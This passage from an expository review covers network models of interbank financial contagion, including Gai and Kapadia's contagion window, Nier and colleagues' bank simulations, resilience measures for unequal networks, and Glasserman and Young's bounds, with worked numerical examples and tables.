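The right row for the published article is uncertain. Both earlier texts use a buffer of 4, as does *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011), a separate re-run of the benchmark that also finds a window. But Hurd and Gleeson give the buffer in the 2010 article as 3.5. With a buffer of 4, a bank with five debtors loses exactly its buffer when one debtor defaults. That bank is safe under Gai and Kapadia's definition of vulnerability, but it fails under their solvency condition, which requires a surplus above zero. A buffer of 3.5 makes the bank clearly vulnerable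 and moves the upper end of the window from 5.8 to 7.5.

### What the simulations found

Gai and Kapadia tested the theory on Poisson networks of 1,000 banks with the buffer at 4. For each value of z, they drew 1,000 networks. In each, they wiped out all the outside assets of one randomly chosen bank, as a large fraud might, and followed the defaults until no more banks failed. They counted the result as an outbreak only if more than 5% of banks defaulted.

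The probability of an outbreak peaked at about 0.8 when z was between 3 and 4. This agrees well with the theory, which gives a chain that starts from one failed bank in an infinite network with z = 3 a 78% chance of never dying out. Near the lower end of the window, the share of banks that failed in an outbreak was about the same as the probability of one, because both equal the size of the giant cluster. An outbreak starts when the shock hits this cluster, and it spreads no further than the cluster's edge.

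In denser networks, with z above 8, Gai and Kapadia never saw more than five outbreaks in 1,000 draws at any value of z, but every bank failed in each outbreak. They take this as evidence that financial networks are robust-yet-fragile.

The average number of defaults per shock hides rare but widespread contagion. If five of 1,000 draws each wipe out all 1,000 banks, the average is only about five defaults. Gai and Kapadia note that such outbreaks fall in the flat, harmless-looking part of their graph of expected defaults. They also point out that the shocks are all alike beforehand, since each is the failure of one ordinary bank, so surviving many of them is little evidence that the system will survive the next. In March 2008 they offered this as a warning about the future. In the 2010 abstract they wrote that the system's resilience before 2007 "should not have been taken as a reliable guide".

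They place the banking systems of rich countries near or above the upper end of the window, because contagious crises are rare there and a study of payment networks found an average degree of about 15. With a buffer of 4, a network that dense is far above the window, and a single failure would almost never spread. The danger, they argue, is a failure that comes after a recession has eroded every bank's capital. By the arithmetic used for the table, a network with z = 15 would return to the window once the buffer fell just below 2.

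Crises would also be rare if loans between banks were simply a weak channel for contagion. The review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) reports that models of this type usually produce little contagion once researchers fit them to real banking systems. Gai and Kapadia see more support for their model in Mistrulli's simulations with Italian data, in which few banks could start contagion but it spread widely in the worst cases.

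### Why rare outbreaks are so wide

The theory behind the window assumes that no bank has more than one failed debtor. This is accurate at the start of a chain in a very large network, but not after failures build up. Safe banks then begin to fail as well.

A bank with eight debtors, which is typical at z = 8, loses 2.5 for each debtor that defaults, so it survives one default and fails after two. If 10% of all banks have failed, the chance that at least two of its debtors are among them is about 19%. If 25% have failed, the chance is about 63%. Lending to many banks therefore protects a bank against a single default but exposes it to many defaults at once, and each round of failures makes the next one larger. In a sparse network, outbreaks stop earlier because many banks have no connection to the giant cluster.

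The same mechanism explains why outbreaks occur in simulations at densities where the calculation rules them out. In an infinite Poisson network with z = 8, a single failure causes about half a further failure on average before the chain stops. But solving for the final number of defaults shows that if slightly more than 0.8% of the banks fail at the outset, nearly all the rest follow. One failed bank is a negligible share of an infinite network, but 0.8% of a 1,000-bank network is only eight banks. A chain of vulnerable banks that starts from one failure reaches a total of eight about four times in 1,000. This is close to the rate in the simulations, though the comparison is rough because eight linked failures are not quite the same as eight scattered ones.

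Gai and Kapadia give the same explanation in general terms. They also ran the benchmark with 10,000 banks, which Watts had found to be roughly enough for simulations to match the theory. They concluded that using 1,000 banks widens the window only slightly.

### Losses that grow as they spread

The 1,000 banks in the benchmark have combined buffers of 4,000, and the initial shock destroys only 80. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where banks pass on no more than they have lost, a shock that small could never bring down the whole system. In this model it can, because a default usually costs creditors more than the loss that caused it. If a bank with four debtors loses 5, it falls only 1 short of paying everyone, yet its creditors lose everything it owes them, which averages 20 across banks.

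Gai and Kapadia defend zero recovery as a description of the immediate aftermath of a default, but they also tried a milder rule. Under this rule, a failed bank leaves unpaid the amount by which its losses exceed its buffer, plus half of its remaining interbank debts to represent bankruptcy costs. The bank in the example would then leave 10.5 unpaid (1 plus half of 19). A creditor with four debtors, including this bank, would lose about 2.6 and survive.

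Outbreaks became less likely under this rule, but the broad results did not change. A defaulting bank still tends to pass on larger losses than it received (10.5 compared with 5), and a bank that has lost several claims pays its own creditors much less.

Without bankruptcy costs, the wide outbreaks would disappear. The first bank to fail could pass on losses of at most about 20, the size of its interbank debts. Each further bank to fail would absorb 4 of those losses, so at most about five others could fail, however dense the network. Gai and Kapadia did not run this case, but the limit follows from the accounting. Their robust-yet-fragile result therefore depends on defaults destroying value as well as on density. Whether it applies to a real system depends partly on how much creditors lose in the short run.

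Fire sales can also increase losses. In further simulations, each failed bank sells all its outside assets, and the price falls by 10% when a tenth of the system's assets have been sold. Other banks must then value their own assets at the lower price. This made outbreaks wider and the window larger, but Gai and Kapadia found the effect limited, partly because outbreaks in the benchmark were already so wide. Under their price formula, once about 5% of banks have failed and sold their outside assets, every other bank loses more than 4, its whole buffer, from the fall in price alone. They add that real prices tend to fall before any bank defaults, so the simulation probably understates the danger.

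### More links and more lending

All these results assume that a bank's total lending does not grow with its number of debtors. Gai and Kapadia also consider cases where it does. If total lending grows more slowly than the number of debtors, each claim still shrinks as the network becomes denser, though less quickly, so there can still be a window, and it is wider. If total lending grows faster than the number of debtors, which they consider implausible, each claim gets larger and more links always mean more risk. Dividing loans unevenly also widens the window, because a well-connected bank may still have one claim large enough to bring it down.

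Their 2009 paper applies this to credit derivatives, contracts in which one firm insures another against a borrower's default. Before the crisis, these contracts drew insurers and hedge funds into the network and increased the number of links between firms and the amounts at stake. The simulation starts with 100 banks, each with a capital buffer of 4 and an average of two interbank links (z = 2). As z rises, banks hold more interbank claims in total (28.5 out of 100 for a bank with 20 debtors), but each claim is smaller. New institutions join the network while total capital stays the same, so the average buffer shrinks.

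As the number of links grew, contagion became less likely but much wider. With an average of five links, an outbreak affected about 5% of the system, and with ten or fifteen it became what Gai and Kapadia call "super-systemic". The experiment also changes other things, including the amount of lending and the size of the buffers, so it does not isolate the effect of density.

### Networks of unequal banks

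In a Poisson network most banks have roughly the same number of loans. Real banking networks typically have a few very large, highly connected banks and many small ones. *Resilience to contagion in financial networks* (Amini, Cont and Minca, 2011) proves results for random networks in which banks can differ in their numbers of debtors and creditors, the sizes of their claims, and their buffers.

Amini and colleagues calculate the final outcome of contagion rather than search for a single chain of defaults. They start with the share of claims that the initial defaults have made worthless, work out which banks fail as a result, update the share, and repeat until it stops changing. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the fraction of banks that default in a random network converges to the calculated fraction as the network grows.

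For small shocks the outcome depends on what they call contagious links, which are claims larger than the creditor's entire buffer. They define a measure of resilience:

1 − Σ j·k·μⱼₖ·pⱼₖ / λ,

where μⱼₖ is the share of banks with j debtors and k creditors, λ is the average degree, and pⱼₖ now stands for the proportion of those banks' claims that are contagious. This is Gai and Kapadia's condition rearranged, with contagious claims taking the place of vulnerable banks. If the measure is positive, a small enough set of initial defaults stays small. If it is negative, a fixed share of the system is connected by contagious links in such a way that the failure of any one of those banks brings down all the others.

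The formula can give a positive value for one network and a negative value for another with the same average degree. Suppose every bank has a buffer equal to 40% of its interbank claims and divides those claims equally among its debtors, so that banks with one or two debtors are vulnerable and the rest are safe. The following networks all have an average degree of 3, but the formula gives a different answer for each.

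| Network | Share of vulnerable banks | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank has 3 debtors and 3 creditors | None | 1 |
| Half the banks have 2 debtors and 2 creditors; half have 4 of each | Half | 1/3 |
| Half the banks have 2 debtors and 4 creditors; half have 4 debtors and 2 creditors | Half | −1/3 |

The last two networks have the same density and the same number of vulnerable banks. In the last one, the vulnerable banks owe money to more creditors, so each failure among them does more damage, and a tiny shock can spread through much of the system.

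Amini and colleagues give three example networks with average degrees of 2, 3 and 4, and resilience measures of 1/3, 1/4 and 1. Under their formula for small shocks, each initial default leads to about three, four and one defaults in total, respectively. The middle network is the least resilient, so resilience neither rises nor falls steadily with density. They conclude that the average number of links is too crude a statistic for a regulator to judge whether a network is safe.

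Amini and colleagues also simulated networks of 10,000 banks modelled on Brazilian data from June 2007, in which a few banks had very many links and a few loans were very large. They compared a network with both kinds of inequality, one with unequal numbers of links but equal loans, and a Poisson network with equal loans. All three had the same average degree. The network with both kinds of inequality was the least resilient. As the banks' capital fell, defaults began to multiply close to the point the formula predicted. An initial default also did more damage when the failed bank had more creditors. They therefore suggest setting capital requirements according to a bank's contagious links, because those links start cascades. They criticise existing rules that weigh each loan by how likely the borrower is to default and may ignore the damage that default would do to others.

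In real networks, small banks tend to deal with large banks more than with each other. Hurd and Gleeson add this tendency to Gai and Kapadia's model and find that it can strongly affect whether a small shock spreads. According to *Understanding Financial Contagion*, studies find that the tendency makes networks more stable when some banks have far more links than others. Hurd and Gleeson also note that, unlike real networks, their infinite networks contain practically no loops of loans.

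The theorem's conditions rule out networks in which the number of links varies too widely, and the Brazilian data lie close to that limit. For networks with such wide variation, *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks* (2016) derives capital requirements that go beyond eliminating contagious links. Those requirements, like Amini and colleagues' measure, guarantee resilience only against shocks whose size tends to zero. Gai and Kapadia's benchmark at z = 8 scores a comfortable 0.66 on that measure, yet in an infinite network with the same density almost every bank fails if slightly more than 0.8% default at the start.

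## Simulated banking systems: connections, capital and concentration

A formula that assumes an infinite network describes a country with a few dozen banks poorly. Nier, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Network models and financial stability*, simulated small banking systems, made one bank fail at a time and counted the failures that followed. The study appeared in a journal in 2007 and as a Bank of England working paper in 2008. Later writers often cite it for the finding that adding links spreads failures up to a point and then contains them.

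### Twenty-five banks

The benchmark system has 25 banks. Each bank lends to each of the others with a probability of 0.2, which is also the network's expected density. On average, 120 of the 600 possible loans exist and each bank has 4.8 lenders.

Outside assets total 100,000 in every experiment. In the benchmark, interbank loans total 25,000, or 20% of all assets, and each loan is the same size, about 208. Each bank has a capital buffer (Nier and colleagues call it net worth) equal to 5% of its own assets. An average bank therefore has outside assets of 4,000 and interbank claims of 1,000. It owes 1,000 to other banks and 3,750 to depositors, which leaves a buffer of 250. When the link probability rises, total interbank lending stays the same, so each loan gets smaller.

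The shock wipes out all the outside assets of one bank. The bank's buffer takes the first part of the loss, its interbank lenders share the next part equally, and its depositors bear the rest. In one run described by Nier and colleagues, a bank lost 4,008, of which its buffer absorbed 226, other banks lost 617 and depositors lost 3,164. Any lender whose share exceeds its buffer also fails and passes on the excess in the same way. Nier and colleagues shock each of the 25 banks in turn, repeat this for 100 random networks and report the average number of defaults.

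Defaults in this model do not destroy value, which limits how many banks can fail, as it would in Gai and Kapadia's model without bankruptcy costs. At most about four more banks can fail with buffers of 250, and about twenty with buffers of 50 (1% of assets).

### The M-shaped curve

The average number of defaults follows an M-shaped curve as the link probability increases. It rises as the first links appear, dips, rises again, and then falls once each lender's share of the losses is small enough to absorb.

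A simplified version of the model shows where the two peaks come from. The losses in the table are calculated by hand, not simulated, for a system in which every bank is average and has a buffer of 150, or 3% of assets.

| Link probability | Lenders per bank | Size of each loan | Approximate defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 2,083 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 1.9 | 521 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 2.9 | 347 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 167 | 7 |
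| 0.30 | 7.2 | 139 | 1 |

At 0.08, the failed bank's lenders each lose 521 and pass on enough of that loss to bring down their own lenders. At 0.12, the lenders' own lenders survive, so the total drops. The total then rises again because the failed bank has more lenders, and each still loses more than 150. Once a loan is smaller than the buffer, only the first bank fails.

Nier and colleagues tested buffers of 1%, 3% and 7%. For average banks, the final drop in failures comes at a link probability of about 0.12 with 7% buffers, 0.28 with 3% and 0.83 with 1%. A well-capitalised system is therefore safest when it is dense, though it does not need to be very dense. With 1% buffers, extra links add failures over most of the range, and by the simplified calculation about 20 of the 25 banks fail just before the drop. They conclude that undercapitalised systems are fragile, "even more so when connectivity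 is high".

Even with buffers of 1% of assets, a complete network of average banks would contain the shock, because each of the other 24 banks would lose 42 and have a buffer of 50. Acemoglu and colleagues would class the shock of 4,000 as large, since it exceeds the whole system's capital of 1,250. But the failed bank's interbank debts of 1,000 are below the paper's debt threshold, which is 1,200 here. If buffers fall below about 0.83% of assets, that threshold drops below 1,000 and the complete network collapses.

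In these simulations, with capital and the shock held constant, adding links first amplifies losses and later absorbs them. Haldane conjectured the opposite order. His order can reappear if a recession first erodes every bank's buffer, a danger that both Nier and colleagues and Gai and Kapadia stress. If buffers fall from 7% to 1%, a dense system that was safe may move into the range where more links amplify losses, even though its own links haven't changed.

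Defaults also rise in steps as capital falls. With the link probability at 0.2, the number of defaults barely changes as buffers fall from 4% to 1%, because the failed bank's lenders fail throughout that range while their own lenders survive. Below 1%, those second-round lenders start to fail too, and defaults rise sharply. With no capital at all, every bank fails. A regulator tracking only the number of failures would therefore get little warning as buffers fell from 4% to 1%.

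### Larger loans and fewer banks

When interbank loans make up a small share of total assets, depositors absorb most of the shock and no other bank fails. Once the share passes 18%, the number of further failures quickly rises from zero to five. Total failures then stay at about six, made up of the first bank to fail and its lenders, an average of 4.8 banks.

This happens even though banks hold capital against their interbank loans as well as their other assets. Larger interbank loans raise every bank's buffer, but each loan grows faster than the buffer behind it. For an average bank, the loan exceeds the buffer once interbank loans make up about 24% of total assets, and for smaller banks this happens at a lower share. Nier and colleagues infer that capital requirements tied to a bank's assets may not be enough, because the danger to the system depends on how much each bank owes to other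 banks.

They also varied the number of banks while holding total outside assets constant. In the 25-bank system, a loss of 4,000 equals all of one bank's outside assets, and only that bank fails. In the ten-bank system, the same loss equals 40% of one bank's outside assets, and three banks fail. The ten-bank system is more fragile even though each bank is larger and has more capital.

Part of that result comes from keeping the link probability at 0.2. With ten banks, each has only 1.8 lenders on average, compared with 4.8 in the larger system. The average loan is therefore about 1,389, nearly seven times as large as before, while buffers are only two and a half times as large. If the ten banks also had 4.8 lenders each, the average loan would be 521, less than the average buffer of 625, and a typical lender would survive. The experiment shows that concentration is dangerous when it leaves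 banks with fewer and larger loans, but it does not separate that effect from the effect of the number of banks.

### Hubs

In one extension, Nier and colleagues give a single bank, the hub, more links than the others and reduce the others' links to keep the total constant. Interbank loans are 30% of assets. As the hub's link probability rises from 20% to about 42%, the number of banks its failure brings down increases from 5.7 to 10, then falls as the probability rises further. At 42% the hub owes other banks roughly as much as it has lost beyond its own buffer, so additional lenders only spread the same loss among more banks.

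Larger simulations confirm the danger of hubs but also show an advantage. In *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion*, Caccioli, Catanach and Farmer use Gai and Kapadia's balance sheets, with capital buffers of 4% and lenders recovering nothing from failed banks. They compare Poisson networks of 10,000 banks with "scale-free" networks, in which a few banks have many links and most have few. An outbreak is less likely in the scale-free network when a randomly chosen bank fails, since most banks have few lenders to infect. It is much more likely there than in the Poisson network when the best-connected bank fails. Whichever bank fails first, the outbreaks that do occur are about as wide in both networks.

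Caccioli and colleagues found that raising the capital buffers of the 5% best-connected banks from 4% to 6% brought no more benefit than doing the same for 5% of banks chosen at random. A bank with many debtors has only a small claim on each, so it seldom fails early in an outbreak. By the time it does, many poorly connected banks have already failed, and preventing its failure comes too late to stop the spread. Extra capital could still help if the initial loss hit the well-connected bank itself.

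Contagion occurs over a wider range of densities when a few banks are very large and others lend to them in proportion to their size, because some claims become large enough to bring down the lender. If such a network is dense, giving extra capital to the biggest 5% of banks cuts the probability of an outbreak by more than half compared with giving the same amount to random banks. Caccioli and colleagues find that losing the best-connected bank is more dangerous than losing the biggest one in sparse networks, but the reverse is true in dense networks.

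Chinazzi, Pegoraro and Fagiolo (2015), in *Defuse the Bomb*, separate the effects of unequal loan sizes and unequal bank sizes, which this experiment combines. They simulate 1,000 banks, 500 times for each setting. Unequal loans widen the range of densities at which contagion occurs, but adding unequal bank sizes as well makes their basic model more stable. They also find that connections matter more than size when a large bank fails, contrary to Caccioli and colleagues' result for dense networks. One possible reason is that Chinazzi and colleagues draw loan sizes at random, regardless of the borrower's size, so a big bank's failure need not cause each lender as large a loss.

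Chinazzi and colleagues then let banks respond to a crisis by recalling short-term loans, which removes links while losses are spreading. In the basic model, outbreaks at high density are rare but spread through the whole system, as Gai and Kapadia found. With recalls, the system can sometimes avoid total collapse, provided that most loans are short-term and banks hold little cash. Cash makes the network more fragile in this model because the capital rules require no buffer against it, so banks with more cash can operate with less capital.

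Eboli showed in 2025 that centralised banking networks contain local trouble but break down abruptly when several core banks are in distress at once, according to *Beyond Invoice Volumes* (2026), a study of credit between small firms. Nier and colleagues built their model on Eboli's earlier work, which treats losses as a flow through a network.

### The critical degree

Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping systemic risk*, ask how many links a bank needs to survive the failure of one partner. Banks in their model lend one another equal amounts, and every loan is matched by one in the other direction. Each bank also invests outside the network. The shocked bank loses its entire investment, while the others earn a normal return. The critical degree is

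k* = (r(1 − f) − u) / ((R − 1)(1 − Λ) + Λ).

Here f is the share of a bank's assets in liquid form, Λ is its capital as a share of assets, and r is the repayment due on each unit of interbank lending. R is the value of each unit invested outside after a normal return, and u is what the shocked bank can still repay, as a share of its assets. The numerator is the total loss that the shocked bank's lenders share, and the denominator is each lender's cushion of profit and capital.

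With r = 1.01, R = 1.02, an interbank share of f = 50% and capital of Λ = 3%, the shocked bank repays nothing. The loss is 50.5% of a bank's assets and the cushion is 4.94%, so the critical degree k* is about 10.2 and a bank needs at least eleven partners to survive. Doubling capital to 6% lowers k* to about 6.4. The survival condition is close to Gai and Kapadia's test for a vulnerable bank, with a period's profit added to the buffer. The threshold is high partly because interbank loans are assumed to make up half of all assets, compared with a fifth in the other simulations.

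Smerlak and colleagues derived the formula for a network without loops in which every bank has the same number of links. They applied it to random networks by assuming that a partner of the shocked bank fails if it has fewer than k* links. They tested this by generating 10,000 networks for each average number of links, both Poisson and scale-free, and solving for all the payments. The approximation closely predicted the average number of failures except in sparse networks, where failures spread to the partners' partners.

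The scale-free networks had a lower peak in average failures than the Poisson networks but a much higher probability of catastrophic failures. In this model, failures hardly spread beyond the shocked bank's immediate partners. A random shock rarely hits a hub, but when it does, many banks fail because the hub has many partners. Gai and Kapadia's dense networks are also robust yet fragile, but there the pattern comes from successive rounds of failure among ordinary banks.

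The difference helps explain a disagreement about networks in which poorly connected banks deal mainly with hubs. Smerlak and colleagues conclude that this arrangement makes contagion worse, because a failed hub is surrounded by weak lenders. Caccioli and colleagues find that it narrows the range of densities at which contagion occurs, because the hubs separate the weak banks and stop failures from passing among them. Smerlak and colleagues measure the immediate damage from a failure, while Caccioli and colleagues measure the chance that a chain of failures keeps going. Which measure matters more depends on whether the first bank to fail is a hub.

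### Banks modelled on the United Kingdom

Most of these simulations give banks the same capital relative to their size, and many make all banks equally large. *Solvency distress contagion risk* (Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson, 2021), a Bank of England staff paper, compares such banks with banks resembling real ones. It simulates systems of 100 banks with four lending patterns at 17 densities from 2% to 50%, and draws 500 networks for each combination. In one pattern, every bank has the same number of links. In another, called core-periphery, a small group of banks lend heavily to one another and the remaining banks deal mainly with that group.

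Their model also differs in how losses spread. Lenders reduce the value of a loan as soon as the borrower's capital falls, since default has become more likely, so losses can spread before any bank fails. A fall in capital raises the risk of default slightly when the borrower has plenty of capital and sharply when it has little. The simulations use two shocks, one in which three banks default and another in which every bank loses half its capital buffer above the regulatory minimum.

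When banks are alike and three of them default, losses in the core-periphery network first rise with density and then fall, as Nier and colleagues found. When the shock instead hits every bank, losses are high at low densities and fall sharply once the network becomes dense. If every bank has the same number of links, density does not change the losses from a shock to every bank. Doubling the number of links halves each loan, but every borrower is in trouble, so the total loss is the same.

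Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson then give the banks the capital and interbank loans that UK banks reported in the second half of 2013. The data cover about 180 firms, and the real network has a density of 2% to 6%. The initial rise disappears when individual banks default, and losses become much smaller. Core banks in the UK data had more capital relative to their interbank loans than core banks in the artificial system, so they absorbed losses that would otherwise have spread. The low-density core-periphery pattern is particularly risky when banks are alike, but much less so with the capital UK banks actually held.

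In their regressions at 5% density, the average number of links helps explain the losses after core banks default if the banks are alike. That relationship is not statistically significant with the more realistic UK balance sheets, but losses still rise with the number of banks exposed to the failed bank. This supports extra capital for hubs, which Caccioli and colleagues found ineffective. Their test raised a few banks' buffers modestly and began with the failure of a random bank, whereas the UK comparison concerns a core that has more capital throughout and starts losing value before it defaults.

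### Averages, settings and the newest simulations

A simulation can vary density while holding capital and total lending constant, which no comparison of real banking systems can do. The result still depends on what the modeller reports. Nier and colleagues mainly report averages, which, as Gai and Kapadia point out, can hide rare but very wide outbreaks. *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks* (2026) instead searches for the most damaging shock of a given size. It also calculates the size below which no shock causes a default. It covers only five artificial networks, some random and some core-periphery, which is too few to establish an effect of density.

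Results also depend on settings unrelated to density. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) uses euro-area data and simulates institutions failing one at a time. Raising the setting that scales banks' liquidity buffers from 0.05 to 0.1 adds eight defaults on average. At 0.2 the outcomes become nearly uniform, and the paper suggests that the shape of the network then sets an upper limit on defaults.

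The effect of density depends most on whether extra links add lending. In nearly all the simulations above, total lending stays fixed. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson also tried keeping each loan the same size, so that every new link increased total lending. Contagion then rose steadily with density and no longer fell at higher densities.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates 220 banks that buy services from 60 AI vendors, and varies the density of lending between the banks. An attack on the most important vendor impairs 128 banks on average, and the losses then spread through interbank loans. With 50% fewer of these loans, the 95th-percentile loss (exceeded in only 5% of runs) is 22% lower. With 50% more, it is 31% higher. If the added loans are as large as the existing ones, total lending also rises, so the higher loss can't be attributed to density alone.

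The size of the effect is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, a table of scenarios, each run 20 times, implies that the denser network raises the average loss by 31% and the 95th-percentile loss by 42%. Leytes, who works for the financial-software company NICE Actimize, generated all the data artificially and warns against treating any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution.

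## Models that reach other conclusions, and the assumptions behind them

### More partners or more dependence

A new loan can give a bank another counterparty, and it can also make the bank depend more heavily on its counterparties as a group. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in *Financial networks and contagion*, treat these separately, calling the number of counterparties diversification and the degree of dependence on them integration. They find that increasing either one can widen or narrow a cascade of failures, depending on its current level.

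In one model, organisations own stakes in one another instead of lending. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015) describes integration as rising when outside shareholders own a smaller share of each organisation. Failure brings bankruptcy costs, and Acemoglu and colleagues explain that these can cause losses for every firm that owns part of the failed one and so start a chain reaction.

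A simplified example shows why the effects change direction. Suppose every firm starts with a project worth 10 and swaps part of it for equal slices of other firms' projects, so its holdings are still worth 10. A firm fails if its holdings fall below 9, and whatever remains of its project then becomes worthless. Now suppose one project loses half its value.

| Share of each project swapped | Partners per firm | Owner's loss from the shock | Loss per partner | Result |
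|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 3 | 0.8 | Only the owner fails |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 1.2 | The owner and its partners fail, and the cascade continues |
| 85% | 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Nobody fails |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 6 | The owner and its partner fail |
| 60% | 7 | 2 | 0.86 | Only the owner fails |

When each firm has five partners, a single failure causes a cascade if firms swap 60% of their projects but not if they swap 40%, because at 60% each partner holds enough of the failed project to fail too. At 85%, the owner keeps so little of its own project that it survives, and no cascade starts. With 60% swapped, the damage is limited to two firms if each has one partner, spreads further with five partners, and is contained with seven because each partner's loss is small enough to survive.

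This seems to conflict with Acemoglu and colleagues' Proposition 3, under which larger interbank debts can only make a network more fragile, but the models differ in whether a firm sheds its own risk. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, larger debts add exposure to other banks and leave each bank with all the risk of its own project. In *Financial Networks and Contagion*, an organisation that becomes more dependent on others also becomes less sensitive to its own investments. Ordinary interbank loans are closer to Acemoglu and colleagues' model, since a bank that lends to another bank still owns its mortgages. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes integration as tending to increase contagion, which fits the example until firms have swapped away most of their own risk.

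Links can also become more concentrated while their average number stays the same. Gofman, whose work Glasserman and Young describe in their survey, built a network that resembles the US market for overnight loans between banks and made its best-connected bank fail. He then capped the number of partners a bank could have and varied the cap. A lower cap reduces the exposures between core banks but also enlarges the core, so the number of failures does not steadily rise or fall as the cap is lowered. He concluded that such a cap can reduce both stability and efficiency.

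The Basel Committee's international standard instead limits the size of exposures. A bank's exposure to any one counterparty may not exceed 25% of its core ("tier one") capital, or 15% between the largest global banks. After a single shock, the complete network in Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem collapses only if each claim exceeds the lender's buffer, which is about four times the general limit. Glasserman and Young therefore see the Basel rule as consistent with the theorem's implications for containing contagion.

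### How often a loss is large enough to spread

The theorem and the simulations begin with a bank that has already suffered a disaster. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, ask how probable such a disaster is and how much the network adds to the losses. They give every bank a probability distribution of losses on its outside assets, then compare the banking system with a copy that has no interbank loans. In the copy, a safe asset or an outside debt replaces each bank's net interbank position, so each bank keeps the same capital buffer.

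Their bounds use three facts about a bank: its outside assets c, its buffer w, and the share β of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions, which they call financial connectivity. A bank can lose at most c. Its owners absorb the first w, and a share β of the rest falls on other banks. The most that its failure can cost them in lost buffers is therefore

β(c − w),

which Glasserman and Young call the bank's contagion index. If a group of banks has combined buffers larger than the index, the failure cannot bring down the whole group. They prove that this holds for any pattern of loans, including loops.

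In one of the paper's examples, a central bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four smaller banks, so its buffer is 10 and β is 40/140, or 2/7. Its contagion index is 40. The smaller banks have buffers of 5 each, or 20 in total. Because 20 is less than 40, the central bank can make them all default, but only if it loses more than 80. At a loss of 80, its shortfall is 70, and the smaller banks' 2/7 share of that is 20, which equals their combined buffers. If each of them had a buffer of more than 10, no loss at the central bank could make them all default.

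Using 2011 stress-test data on the 50 largest European banks, Glasserman and Young estimate that the contagion index averages 3.2 times a bank's own buffer. A typical bank's failure therefore can't cause a whole group of banks to default if their combined buffers are more than 3.2 times its own, unless losses also spread by another route.

They call contagion from one bank to a group weak if the group's banks are more likely to fail through independent losses of their own than through that contagion. Suppose every loss in the example, from zero to all of a bank's outside assets, is equally likely. The central bank then has a 47% chance of losing more than 80, and there is a 61% chance that all five banks independently lose more than their own buffers, so contagion is weak.

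They prove that contagion is always weak when all banks hold the same amount of outside assets. This holds for any network and a wide range of loss distributions, including the normal and the exponential. A single loss has to use up several buffers in turn, and these distributions make one very large loss less likely than several independent moderate ones. In an example from their 2016 survey, a mortgage company with assets of 100 and a buffer of 5 owes its entire debt of 95 to a bank that also has a buffer of 5. The company must lose 10 before the bank fails. Under these distributions, if the company has a 1% chance of losing 5, its chance of losing 10 is below 0.01%.

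Glasserman and Young also limit how much the network can add to expected losses, counting all reductions in the value of assets, including claims between banks. If each bank has at most a 1% chance of defaulting on its own, and no bank owes more than 43% of its debts to other banks (the highest share in their European estimates), the network adds at most 1.75%. If bankruptcy costs equal half of each failed bank's shortfall, the limit rises to 4.2%.

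These limits are low partly because the inputs are mild. If the chance of default rose to 10%, as it might in a recession, the first formula's limit on what the network can add would be 17.5%. If the chance of default were 1% but banks owed up to 95% of their debts to one another, the limit would be 20%. An average is also a poor guide to the rare, very wide collapses that worry Gai and Kapadia. The result on weak contagion can also fail when extreme losses are fairly common, because Glasserman and Young show that one huge loss may then be more likely than several independent moderate ones. This can reverse again if banks' losses tend to occur together.

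### Who gets paid first, and when

Acemoglu and colleagues object, in a footnote to their 2015 article, that Glasserman and Young's model has no senior outside creditors, which they say implicitly caps the size of the shock and so limits contagion. However, both models prevent a bank from losing more than its outside assets. They differ mainly in how much of the loss reaches other banks. Outside creditors in Glasserman and Young's model rank equally with banks, so they share the loss from the beginning rather than only after the banks have lost everything.

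The order in which creditors are paid changes the outcome in the five-bank complete network. If outsiders are paid first, a shock of 8 to bank 1 brings down all five banks. When all creditors rank equally instead, outsiders bear 3.3 of the 7 that bank 1 cannot pay, and each of the other four banks loses 0.92. Each can absorb a loss of 1, so all four survive. Equal ranking raises the shock needed to bring down the whole system from 5 to 8.6.

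Glasserman and Young reply that assuming a failed bank repays other banks last builds more contagion into the model. They consider it problematic to rank claims by the type of lender, because banks, companies and individuals all own bank debt and deposits. Which assumption is better depends on whether the law gives depositors priority.

Even when outsiders are paid first in the complete network, all five banks are more likely to fail from their own losses than from contagion that starts at Bank 1. If all losses up to 10 are again equally likely, Bank 1 has a 50% chance of losing more than 5 and bringing down the system. The chance that all five banks independently lose more than 1 and fail is 59%. Both chances shrink when large losses are rarer, but the second remains higher under the distributions Glasserman and Young consider. The theorem still correctly describes what a large shock would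 do in this network.

The theorem also assumes that all debts come due at the same time. Donaldson, Piacentino and Yu revisit it with longer-term debt, and the difference in timing could matter. In the five-bank ring, a shock of 4.5 causes four defaults because each bank needs its neighbour's payment on the day its own debts come due. If interbank debts came due only after the projects had finished, bank 1 would still fail, but banks 2 to 5 would each have 10 on the day they owed 9 to outsiders. Bank 1 would miss its payment too late to force another bank to abandon a project.

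### Lenders who react before a default

Glasserman and Young think that simple chains of default have limited effects, and that serious contagion needs another mechanism, such as fire sales or a loss of confidence. They cite a Basel Committee estimate that about two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty credit risk in the 2007–2009 crisis came from falls in the market value of claims, and a third from actual defaults.

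Battiston, Delli Gatti and colleagues (2012), in *Liaisons dangereuses*, model lenders who penalize a bank when it weakens. Each bank's financial robustness, meaning its capital as a share of its assets, moves up and down at random, and the bank fails if its robustness reaches zero. Every quarter, the bank's lenders check whether its robustness has fallen by more than is normal for that bank. If so, they raise its interest rate, demand more collateral or refuse to renew loans, which reduces its robustness by a further fixed amount.

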